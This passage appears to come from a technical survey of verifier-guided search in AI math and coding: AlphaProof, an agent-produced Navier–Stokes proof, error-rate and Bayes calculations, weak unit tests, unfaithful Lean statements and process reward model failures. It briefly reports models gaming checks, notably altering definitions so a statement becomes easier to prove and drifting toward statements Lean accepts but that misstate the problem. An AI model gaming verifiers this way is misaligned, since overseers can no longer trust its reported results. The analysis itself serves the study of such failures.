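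| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

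The table doesn't separate the effect of training on variants from the effect of extra computation, because the largest budget is a thousand times the 12-hour one. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search alone gained about 4 percentage points on the IMO problems for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, another thousandfold increase would have taken it to about 56%, close to the 58% in the last row, though search may well level off before then.

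At the 2024 IMO, after human experts had translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

Some of these problems required finding an answer as well as proving it. For those, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one within ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the hardest. Because a disproof is exact, AlphaProof could safely discard any answer it disproved, but failing to disprove an answer was very weak evidence that it was correct.

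Training with verifiers also complicates the claim that newer models plan by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues suggested in 2024 that plans from a loop with sound verifiers would make better training data. Developers of reasoning models have since relied heavily on a similar idea, rewarding a model during training when a program confirms its answer. Such a model may not need a verifier while it plans, but verifiers helped it learn to plan. Some developers also train models on records of whole searches, including wrong turns, whereas AlphaProof is trained only on proofs that worked.

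### Single steps or whole proofs

A language model can also write an entire proof and have Lean check it only at the end. Lean immediately catches only illegal tactics, so checking each step of a long proof doesn't save as much computation as it would if Lean were a prefix oracle, when the saving would be large. The saving shrinks further if the model plans the argument well before it writes the first line.

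Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with two language models from 2025 that write proofs mixed with explanations in ordinary language. On the Putnam problems, Kimina-Prover Preview solved 1.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with its smallest budget. The gap was much narrower on easier school competition problems, where the two models solved 81% and 89% and AlphaProof solved 96%.

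These numbers can't be credited to step-level search, because the systems also differ in their networks, training data and amount of computation. They were also tested on different versions of the school problems, since Hubert and colleagues had corrected faulty statements. A controlled test would use the same trained network and the same amount of computation, and change only whether Lean checks each tactic or the finished proof. The comparison between stages of AlphaProof's training is closer to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the proposer accounts for a large part of the difference.

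### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and the question became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that such a flow can, at least under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its agents found the proof. An agent is a copy of a language model that works on its own with tools, such as one for running code.

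The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026) estimates in the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

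Lean was used only after the agents had a complete argument, so this seems a more limited success for pairing a proposer with an exact verifier than it first appears. OpenAI does not say that any exact verifier rejected steps along the way. The agents could run code, so they may have tested calculations or even parts of the proof. They could also criticize each other's work in their messages. The account does not explain how they decided which ideas to keep.

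It does describe some selection between groups. OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed them on to the others. The company also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. This resembles search with an intermediate goal, except that people chose the goal and decided what to do once the agents reached it.

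The proposer was also unusually strong. OpenAI used an unreleased model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the run. Nor did the agents start from nothing. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relies heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singular flow from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their construction had produced infinite speeds, but only with an outside force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem. A large part of the path was therefore public before the first agent started. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has also raised the possibility that OpenAI's models benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but can't rule out that anonymized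 usage data helped to improve its models.)

Lean made it possible to trust the Navier–Stokes result quickly. Specialists mainly had to confirm that the formal statement matched the prize problem, instead of checking a long argument by thousands of agents line by line. AlphaProof runs Lean on every tactic, so it catches an illegal step within a fraction of a second. But in the Navier–Stokes run, as far as OpenAI has described it, a fatal gap could have gone undetected by Lean for all 88 hours.

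## What do wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cost?

Lean accepts only valid proofs, but most verifiers sometimes reject something right or accept something wrong. If the search never returns to a rejected step, a wrong rejection can keep it from finding the solution. If an exact check comes later, a wrong acceptance only wastes time. Without that check, the wrongly accepted result can become the final answer.

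### Wrong rejections during the search

Suppose a problem has one solution of D steps and the verifier judges each step once. If it wrongly rejects a correct step with probability r, it accepts the whole solution with probability (1 − r)^D. The same formula applies to a proposer working alone, with the proposer's error rate in place of r. A 100-step solution has at least an even chance of being accepted only if r is below about 0.7%.

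Phua and colleagues compared the two errors in their satisfiability experiment by flipping some of the exact solver's verdicts on dead ends at random.

| Share of verdicts flipped | Problems solved when viable positions get rejected | Problems solved when dead ends get accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

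Even when the solver let half of the dead ends through, the search solved every problem, because it later ran into a contradiction and backtracked. After a wrong rejection, it never looked at that branch again. (Phua and colleagues call a wrong rejection a "false positive", because their verifier looks for dead ends. Most work on sampled answers uses the same term for a wrong acceptance.)

The single-path formula is too pessimistic for these problems. A solution path had about 20 branch points, so at a 10% error rate it should survive only 12% of the time, yet the search solved 89% of the problems. The difference comes from problems with several solution paths. With R separate paths, the chance that at least one survives is

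1 − (1 − (1 − r)^D)^R.

The two solutions on the four-queens board share no steps. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of viable prefixes, each solution survives 66% of the time, and at least one survives 88% of the time. For a 100-step problem with r = 2%, having ten separate solution paths instead of one raises the chance that at least one survives from 13% to 76%. But solution paths often share their first steps, and wrongly rejecting a shared prefix removes every path that begins with it.

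The search can also query the verifier several times about the same step and take the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, three queries reduce r from 5% to 0.7%, and five reduce it to 0.1%. A 100-step path then survives 48% of the time with three queries per step and 89% with five, compared with 0.6% with one. Repeated queries don't help if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same step, as an ordinary program does.

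### Wrong acceptances with an exact check at the end

A wrong acceptance can't hide the solution, but the extra search may still be long. Suppose each position has b options and the verifier accepts each dead end with probability a, independently of the others. Ruling out a wrong step takes one check if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts it, the search also has to check its b continuations, and each of those again gets through with probability a. The expected number of checks is

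1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

If ab is less than 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − ab), however deep the tree is. With three options and a = 20%, a wrong step takes at most 2.5 checks on average. At a = 50%, each level of the dead branch needs 1.5 times as many checks as the one before, so a branch 30 levels deep takes about 380,000. An exact check at the end keeps wrong acceptances from producing a wrong answer, but the number of checks stays small only if the verifier accepts, on average, fewer than one option per step in a dead branch.

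This favours lenient verifiers for unfinished candidates, such as the conflict check on the chessboard.

### When nothing checks the accepted answer

Many tasks have no exact check at the end, so the search returns whatever the verifier accepts. Let P be the chance that a complete answer is right. Of 10,000 answers with P = 1%, 100 are right. A verifier with r = 5% accepts 95 of them. If a = 2%, it also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong answers. Only 95 of the 293 accepted answers are right, or about 32%. In general, Bayes' rule gives the share as

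P(1 − r) / (P(1 − r) + (1 − P)a).

More attempts don't raise this share. The search accepts an answer after 34 attempts on average, and that answer has a 32% chance of being right no matter which attempt produced it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the chance of success within N attempts as this share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers.

| Attempts | Success with an exact verifier | Success with r = 5% and a = 2% |
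|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 32% |

With ten attempts, the two verifiers look nearly equal. A short trial can therefore make an inadequate verifier seem good enough for a long search.

Reducing a raises the ceiling much more than reducing r. The share would rise only from 32% to 34% if the verifier never rejected a right answer, but to 83% if it accepted a tenth as many wrong answers. A better proposer would help about as much, since raising P to 10% would bring the share to 84%.

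Depth makes the problem worse, because P shrinks as p^D when the proposer writes whole candidates alone. The table assumes a 99% chance of getting each step right (p = 0.99) and r = 5%.

| Depth D | Chance P that a candidate is right | Accepted answers that are right, a = 2% | Accepted answers that are right, a = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 300 | 5% | 71% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 24% | 76% |
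| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 2% |

At a depth of 1,000, if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers (a = 2%), the search returns an answer after about 50 attempts, but 99.8% of the answers it returns are wrong. With an exact verifier, the search would need about 23,000 attempts. Cutting a by a factor of ten extends the depth by only about 230 steps at the same reliability, whereas cutting the proposer's error rate per step by a factor of ten extends it about tenfold.

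Asking the verifier more often may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares one call to a model judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with a majority vote over nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nine calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority vote often accepted them too. On the GPQA science questions, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate there by 4.8 percentage points.

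By Bayes' rule, extra calls raise the ceiling only if they increase the chance of accepting a right answer by a larger factor than the chance of accepting a wrong one.

### Unit tests that miss mistakes

Programming is a good place to measure the ceiling, because researchers can write a second, fuller set of tests and use it to grade the first. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and counted a program as right only if it also passed the much larger set of tests in the extended version, HumanEval+.

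One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program was supposed to sort number words such as "three" and "one", but it kept only one copy of each word.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. For several models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. With the original tests as the verifier, these models therefore could not match GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the same limit applies with any verifier when a weaker model's accepted answers are right less often than a stronger model's single unchecked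 attempts. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would remove much of it.

Tests can catch a weak model's mistakes more often than a strong model's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, but it also makes fewer of them, so its accepted programs can still be right more often. For example, suppose the tests accept every right program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a = 1.5%, then 88% of its accepted programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a = 31%, the share is 97%. The false acceptance rate depends on the proposer as well as the tests, so it needs to be measured again whenever the proposer changes.

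### When to stop trying

For a single problem, an accepted answer is equally likely to be right on every attempt. Over a set of problems, later acceptances are less likely to be right, because easy problems tend to get an accepted answer sooner, leaving a larger share of hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, and the proposer writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

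The table follows the exercises that are still without an accepted program at each attempt.

| Attempt | Easy exercises among those left | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the proposer should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If the harm is twice the good, the proposer should stop after one. If the harm is ten times the good, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models Stroebl and colleagues considered.

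Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly with 200 programs per exercise from two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models. With smaller penalties, the best number varied more. Wrong acceptances increased sharply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models could make many more attempts. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

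How heavily to weigh wrong acceptances against wrong rejections depends on the use. Many wrong acceptances are tolerable when a programmer reads every line before using it, but not when an agent installs its own security patches.

### Choosing a threshold

Unit tests either pass or fail, but many other verifiers give scores, so someone has to set a threshold for accepting an answer. A higher threshold reduces a and increases r. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of right answers accepted, 1 − r, against the share of wrong answers accepted, a, at every threshold.

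The main result of *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is that, for a given problem, P and this curve completely determine the accuracy of two common methods: rejection sampling, which returns the first answer above the threshold, and best-of-N.

At very high thresholds, the verifier accepts hardly any answers, right or wrong. The ceiling then depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which is the slope s of the ROC curve at its lower left end. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches

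sP / (sP + 1 − P).

If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 100%.

Early results can mislead if they come only from a lenient threshold. Suppose P = 10% and each of two verifiers can discard half of the wrong answers without losing a right one. At that threshold both raise the accuracy to 18%, so a trial would show no difference between them. A higher threshold doesn't improve the first verifier's accuracy, because it can't distinguish the remaining answers. The second gives its top score to 40% of the right answers and only 0.4% of the wrong ones, so a search that waits for a top score takes about 23 attempts and is right 92% of the time.

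Dorner and colleagues observed this with real models. When a small Qwen model answered school arithmetic problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few attempts but differently with more. They also prove that results from few attempts can't, in general, predict accuracy with many.

They also compare the two methods at the same average number of attempts. Rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, which roughly means that answers with higher scores are always more likely to be right. The advantage is clearest with an exact verifier. With P = 10%, rejection sampling finds a right answer after 10 attempts on average, while best-of-10 fails 35% of the time. Best-of-N always makes the same number of attempts, so it wastes some on easy cases and stops too early on unlucky ones. But its compute use is predictable,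 and its attempts can run in parallel. If a few wrong answers score highest of all, the curve isn't concave, and extra attempts can lower the accuracy of both methods.

A strict threshold also needs enough attempts to make up for its wrong rejections. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests a learned verifier on an agent's solutions to real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, submitting only solutions that scored at least 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. The study's planning method therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four onwards. These success rates count a missing solution the same as a wrong one. If a wrong solution does more harm than a missing one, the verifier may be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

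### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier can be exact and still let mistakes through if it checks the wrong property. Mathematics benchmarks often compare only the final answer with an answer key. This is an exact test of whether the number is right, but it can make many errors when used to test whether the reasoning is sound.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft study, found correct answers with flawed reasoning across open models, problem sets and sampling methods. Taking more samples did not fix this. Coverage was especially vulnerable because it counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt matches the answer key.

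Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A proposer that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the key on each attempt, and a 63% chance of matching it at least once in a thousand attempts. Real models don't guess at random, but they can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, either by assuming that a pattern in small cases continues or by making two mistakes that cancel out. The faulty reasoning may be harmless to someone who only needs the number, but it matters to someone who wants a proof or who trains another model on the reasoning.

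The answer key can also be wrong. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review by the research group Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI said a human review would follow, so the final figure may differ. If the key has the wrong number, an exact comparison rejects every correct solution and accepts only those that reach the same wrong number.

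### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker avoids the problem of lucky answers because it checks every line, but the formal statement being proved may differ from what the author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with its endpoints, reaches a highest value.

- The correct version says that if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y.
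- The second version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty. It is false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- The third version says that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be the same point as y.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The second leads to wrong rejections, because even a perfect prover can't prove it. The third leads to a wrong acceptance, because a prover can prove it in one line and seem to have proved the theorem.

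*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make such errors when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted the translations as faithful for only 57.7% of the statements. Human reviewers examined all 67 well-formed translations that the judges rejected and confirmed 54 as real errors.

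Feedback from Lean contributed to the gap. When Lean reported an error, the agent could revise its translation until Lean accepted it. This produced many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the increase came from statements that failed the test of meaning. The feedback steered the agent towards statements that Lean would accept, even if they didn't match the textbook.

A GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of the translations by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those by GPT-5.2 without tools. It rejected 54 of the two newer models' well-formed translations, but a closer review by other models found only 4 real translation errors among them. Bayes' rule applies to rejections too. If the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate while the translator improves, most of the judge's rejections will eventually be wrong.

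Research problems are harder to state correctly than textbook theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended problem. An audit of 100 statements, sampled from those that aren't open problems, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

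Only those three could credit a prover with a result it hadn't achieved, but even a few such errors matter because provers succeed on easy statements far more often than on hard ones. Suppose 3 of every 100 open problems are mistakenly stated in a weaker form that is easy to prove, and a system proves all of these and 1% of the rest. About three-quarters of its proofs would then settle the wrong statement. When the maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find across the collection, they mostly discover faulty statements, so they check every result on an open problem by hand.

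*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, also describes faulty statements as likely to be easier to settle. But it cites more encouraging evidence from an earlier system. Human reviewers checked all 44 conjectures that system had solved and found no faulty statements. The share of faulty statements seems to depend heavily on who wrote the statements and how carefully others checked them.

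Sometimes the error is in the original problem. Paul Erdős's problem 978, as numbered in an online catalogue, needed several extra conditions that nobody had written down until people tried to state it in Lean. *h1* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, reports eight results on problems from *Formal Conjectures*, two of which came only after a correction to the formal statement.

Even when the statement is correct, someone has to decide which proofs to allow. Lean's `native_decide` command accepts the result of running a compiled program, so a proof that uses it also depends on the compiler being correct. *h1* reports that excluding this command removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs of another prover. A model can also change definitions in the surrounding file so that the same statement means something easier to prove. *Formal Conjectures* uses separate tools to detect such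 changes and doesn't allow `native_decide`.

The maintainers test new definitions by proving simple facts about them. For example, if a definition of "prime" allows 1, a one-line test can reveal the mistake before anyone spends a week on a conjecture about primes. They also run AlphaProof on new statements, because a quick proof or disproof of a supposedly hard problem is a sign that the statement is wrong.

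Another safeguard is to settle the statement before looking for a proof, so that the prover cannot choose an easier version. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation and file imports.

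## Why can more search against a learned score give worse answers?

Many searches rank the candidates by a learned score and keep the highest, without a yes-or-no check from the verifier. Every learned score contains errors, and ranking by it favours candidates whose errors raise their scores. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the search finds a right step, but also that a wrong step gets a higher score than it deserves.

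### How a process reward model gets its scores

A PRM learns from solutions with a label on every step. Human experts can supply the labels, but their time is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the labeling by defining a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. A language model, the *completer*, finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program compares the answers with the answer key. The *soft label* is the share of right answers. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

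A network then learns to predict the label from the unfinished solution alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with about 500,000 problems. They took a Qwen model and replaced the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a single number. With soft labels, the training is ordinary regression, which adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the label. With hard labels, they used the cross-entropy loss

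−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

where y is the label and s the score. In both cases, the best a network can do is to output the average label of all the prefixes it can't tell apart. Some of those prefixes deserve more than the average and some less.

The two labels also measure different things. If the completer succeeds half the time from a prefix, the soft label is 0.5 on average, give or take 0.18, and the hard label is almost always 1. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time, the hard label is still 1 a third of the time.

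Suppose a solution about three boxes of twelve eggs contains the line "3 × 12 = 38". If the completer corrects this to 36 every time, all eight answers come out right and the wrong line gets a perfect label. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this error and its opposite, where a right step gets a low label because the completer makes a mistake later. They produced hard labels with seven Qwen models, and these matched human judgments of the same steps only 61% to 67% of the time.

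These errors carry over to the trained verifier. On olympiad problems, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples found the first error in 13% of the flawed solutions and passed 41% of the flawless ones. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples found the first error in 36% and passed 87%. On grade-school problems, the automatic labels gave slightly better results than the human ones.

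Those tests measure whether each step is correct, but a search depends on whether the proposer can still reach a correct answer from the prefix. If the proposer will correct "3 × 12 = 38" on the next line, the prefix is viable and a high score does no harm. But the label records what the completer would do, and a different proposer may not correct the error.

### One viable prefix against a crowd

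Suppose a search compares a viable prefix with wrong ones, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The viable prefix's true value is higher by two standard deviations of that error. A given wrong prefix scores higher only if its error exceeds the viable prefix's error by more than two standard deviations. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single error, so this happens about 8% of the time.

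When the viable prefix competes with a hundred others, it has to outscore the one with the largest positive error. That error averages about +2.5, which is more than the viable prefix's advantage.

| Wrong rivals | Chance that a wrong prefix scores highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

The verifier is the same in every row. It ranks 92% of prefix pairs correctly, but when a search uses it to pick one prefix out of 101, the pick is wrong two times in three. The candidate with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

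In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a theorem about this for searches that keep only the highest-scoring prefix at each step. They assume that each score is the sum of the true value, a bounded bias and an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. They also assume that σ and the bound on the bias may shrink as the solution gets longer, but never grow.

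Let V be the number of viable prefixes among the candidates and W the number of wrong ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any wrong one once the bias is included, and let Φ(x) be the chance that a standard bell-curve error is below x. Then for any cutoff λ, the search picks a wrong prefix with probability at least

Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W].

The first factor is the chance that every viable prefix has an error below λ. The second is the chance that at least one wrong prefix has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overcome the largest possible lead. When both happen, a wrong prefix must have the highest score. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

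In the example with a hundred rivals, the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at least 45% with the best choice of λ. The true rate is 68%, so the theorem can considerably underestimate how often the search fails.

### Whether extra candidates help

In the table above, the number of wrong rivals grows while the number of viable prefixes stays at one. This can happen if the proposer has already found the only good step, but a larger set of candidates usually contains more viable ones too. Joo and Klabjan account for this in a second theorem, which separates two ways to fail. The proposer may produce no viable candidate, which they call a failure of coverage. If each of N candidates is viable with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Selection fails when there is a viable candidate but the verifier scores a wrong one higher.

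The table shows the split for a weak proposer with p = 1%, where viable prefixes again have an advantage of two standard deviations.

| Candidates N | No viable candidate | Viable candidate outscored | Viable candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | – | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 35% | 65% |

Between 10 and 100 candidates, much of the new coverage is wasted because the verifier doesn't pick out the viable prefixes. The last column still rises throughout, because in this model a higher score always makes a prefix more likely to be viable, and the top score increases with the number of candidates. Random noise of this kind can make extra search inefficient, but it can't make the choice worse as long as the proposer keeps producing viable prefixes at the same rate.

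More search makes the choice worse only if the verifier systematically overrates some wrong prefixes. Suppose 10% of candidates are viable and score 0.8, 89% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but score 0.9. The last group might be fluent but subtly circular arguments. The search chooses a viable prefix only if its N candidates include at least one viable prefix and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N.

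| Candidates N | At least one is viable | Search chooses a viable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 5% |

The search improves up to about 23 candidates, then gets steadily worse. A developer who stopped testing at 25 would miss the decline. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which a few wrong answers score highest. A search that chooses by score at every step faces this problem each time.

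### How the failures add up over many steps

A search that keeps one prefix can't recover from a wrong choice, because it has thrown the alternatives away. Joo and Klabjan show that if the chance of failure at step t is at least δ_t, the search stays on a viable path to the end with probability at most

(1 − δ_1) × (1 − δ_2) × … × (1 − δ_D).

This has the same form as p^D for a proposer working alone. With only one wrong rival per step, the 8% error rate from the example gives a 44% chance of completing 10 steps without an error and a 9% chance of completing 30.

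Beam search tolerates more scoring errors. If it keeps eight prefixes, it loses the path only when at least eight wrong ones outscore every viable one. With one viable prefix and a hundred rivals, this cuts the chance of failure at a single step from 68% to just under 30%, which is still far too high for a 30-step solution. This calculation also assumes that the wrong prefixes' scores are independent. If eight versions of the same bad idea share an error that raises their scores, they can fill the whole beam, which is why the remedy Joo and Klabjan propose gives up some score for variety.

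Their experiments with ordinary beam search agree only partly with the theory. They used two small language models as proposers and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. With a Qwen proposer and a budget of 16, beam search solved 72.4% of the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 75.2% for best-of-N. With a budget of 64 the two were almost level, at 76.6% and 76.8%, and with a Phi proposer beam search was slightly ahead. Beam search was more accurate with the larger budget in all eight combinations of proposer and problem set. So more search did not make the answers worse in these tests, but guiding every step was often no better than scoring whole solutions.

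### Where the scores are least reliable

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) made this comparison across more search methods and 23 sets of mathematics problems. The proposer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was the PRM its developers released for it. Best-of-8 generated eight complete solutions and chose the one whose last step scored highest. The other methods used the scores to decide which unfinished solutions to extend.

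| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight samples right | 79.8% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Beam search, four prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Best of 6 next steps, one prefix kept | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Best of 20 next steps, one prefix kept | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
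| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

The first row shows that the proposer often wrote a right answer that the verifier didn't choose. An exact verifier would have scored about seven percentage points higher than best-of-8 with the same eight samples. Increasing the number of next steps from 6 to 20 didn't help.

The differences between best-of-8 and both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are small enough to be chance. Tree search's lower overall average comes entirely from one multiple-choice science set, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, a small gain for eleven times as many tokens.

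Greedy best-first search is a special case because its 46.0% mostly reflects searches that never finished. It reached a final answer in only 52.7% of runs. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree, however short, so high scores on early prefixes probably kept drawing it back to the top. A version with a bonus for longer prefixes did little better, at 48.1%.

Cinquin and colleagues then measured how closely the scores tracked the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They describe this as reliability that "degrades with reasoning depth", meaning that the scores are less reliable when more of the solution is still unwritten.

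The verifier's scores are least reliable at the early steps, where a step-by-step search rules out the most solutions. A wrong choice at the first of 30 steps discards every solution that began differently. Best-of-8 uses only the last score of each solution. Monte Carlo tree search, as run in the paper, also used only the scores of finished solutions, and it had the best average rank of the tree searches.

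The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike the PRM's training data than on similar ones, though by about 30 steps from the end it was equally low on both. The study covers only one small proposer and one PRM, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. Verifiers will probably still be less reliable further from the end, because scoring an early step requires predicting steps the proposer hasn't written yet.

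### Falling behind repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, changed as they increased the amount of search. They compared beam search with repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions. The proposers were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The verifiers were PRMs trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels and networks trained to predict from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be right.

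With one finished solution, PRM guidance raised coverage on grade-school problems by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on those problems and by nearly 30 on the harder MATH problems. The table shows the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath with a network that predicts the final outcome.

| MATH problems | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
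|---|---|---|
| Level 1, the easiest | +12 points | −3 points |
| Level 3 | +21 points | −16 points |
| Level 5, the hardest | +7 points | −24 points |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1 point | −33 points |

Guided search did worst on the problems where search should help most. It also took more computation, because the proposer wrote eight candidates for each step of every solution the search kept.

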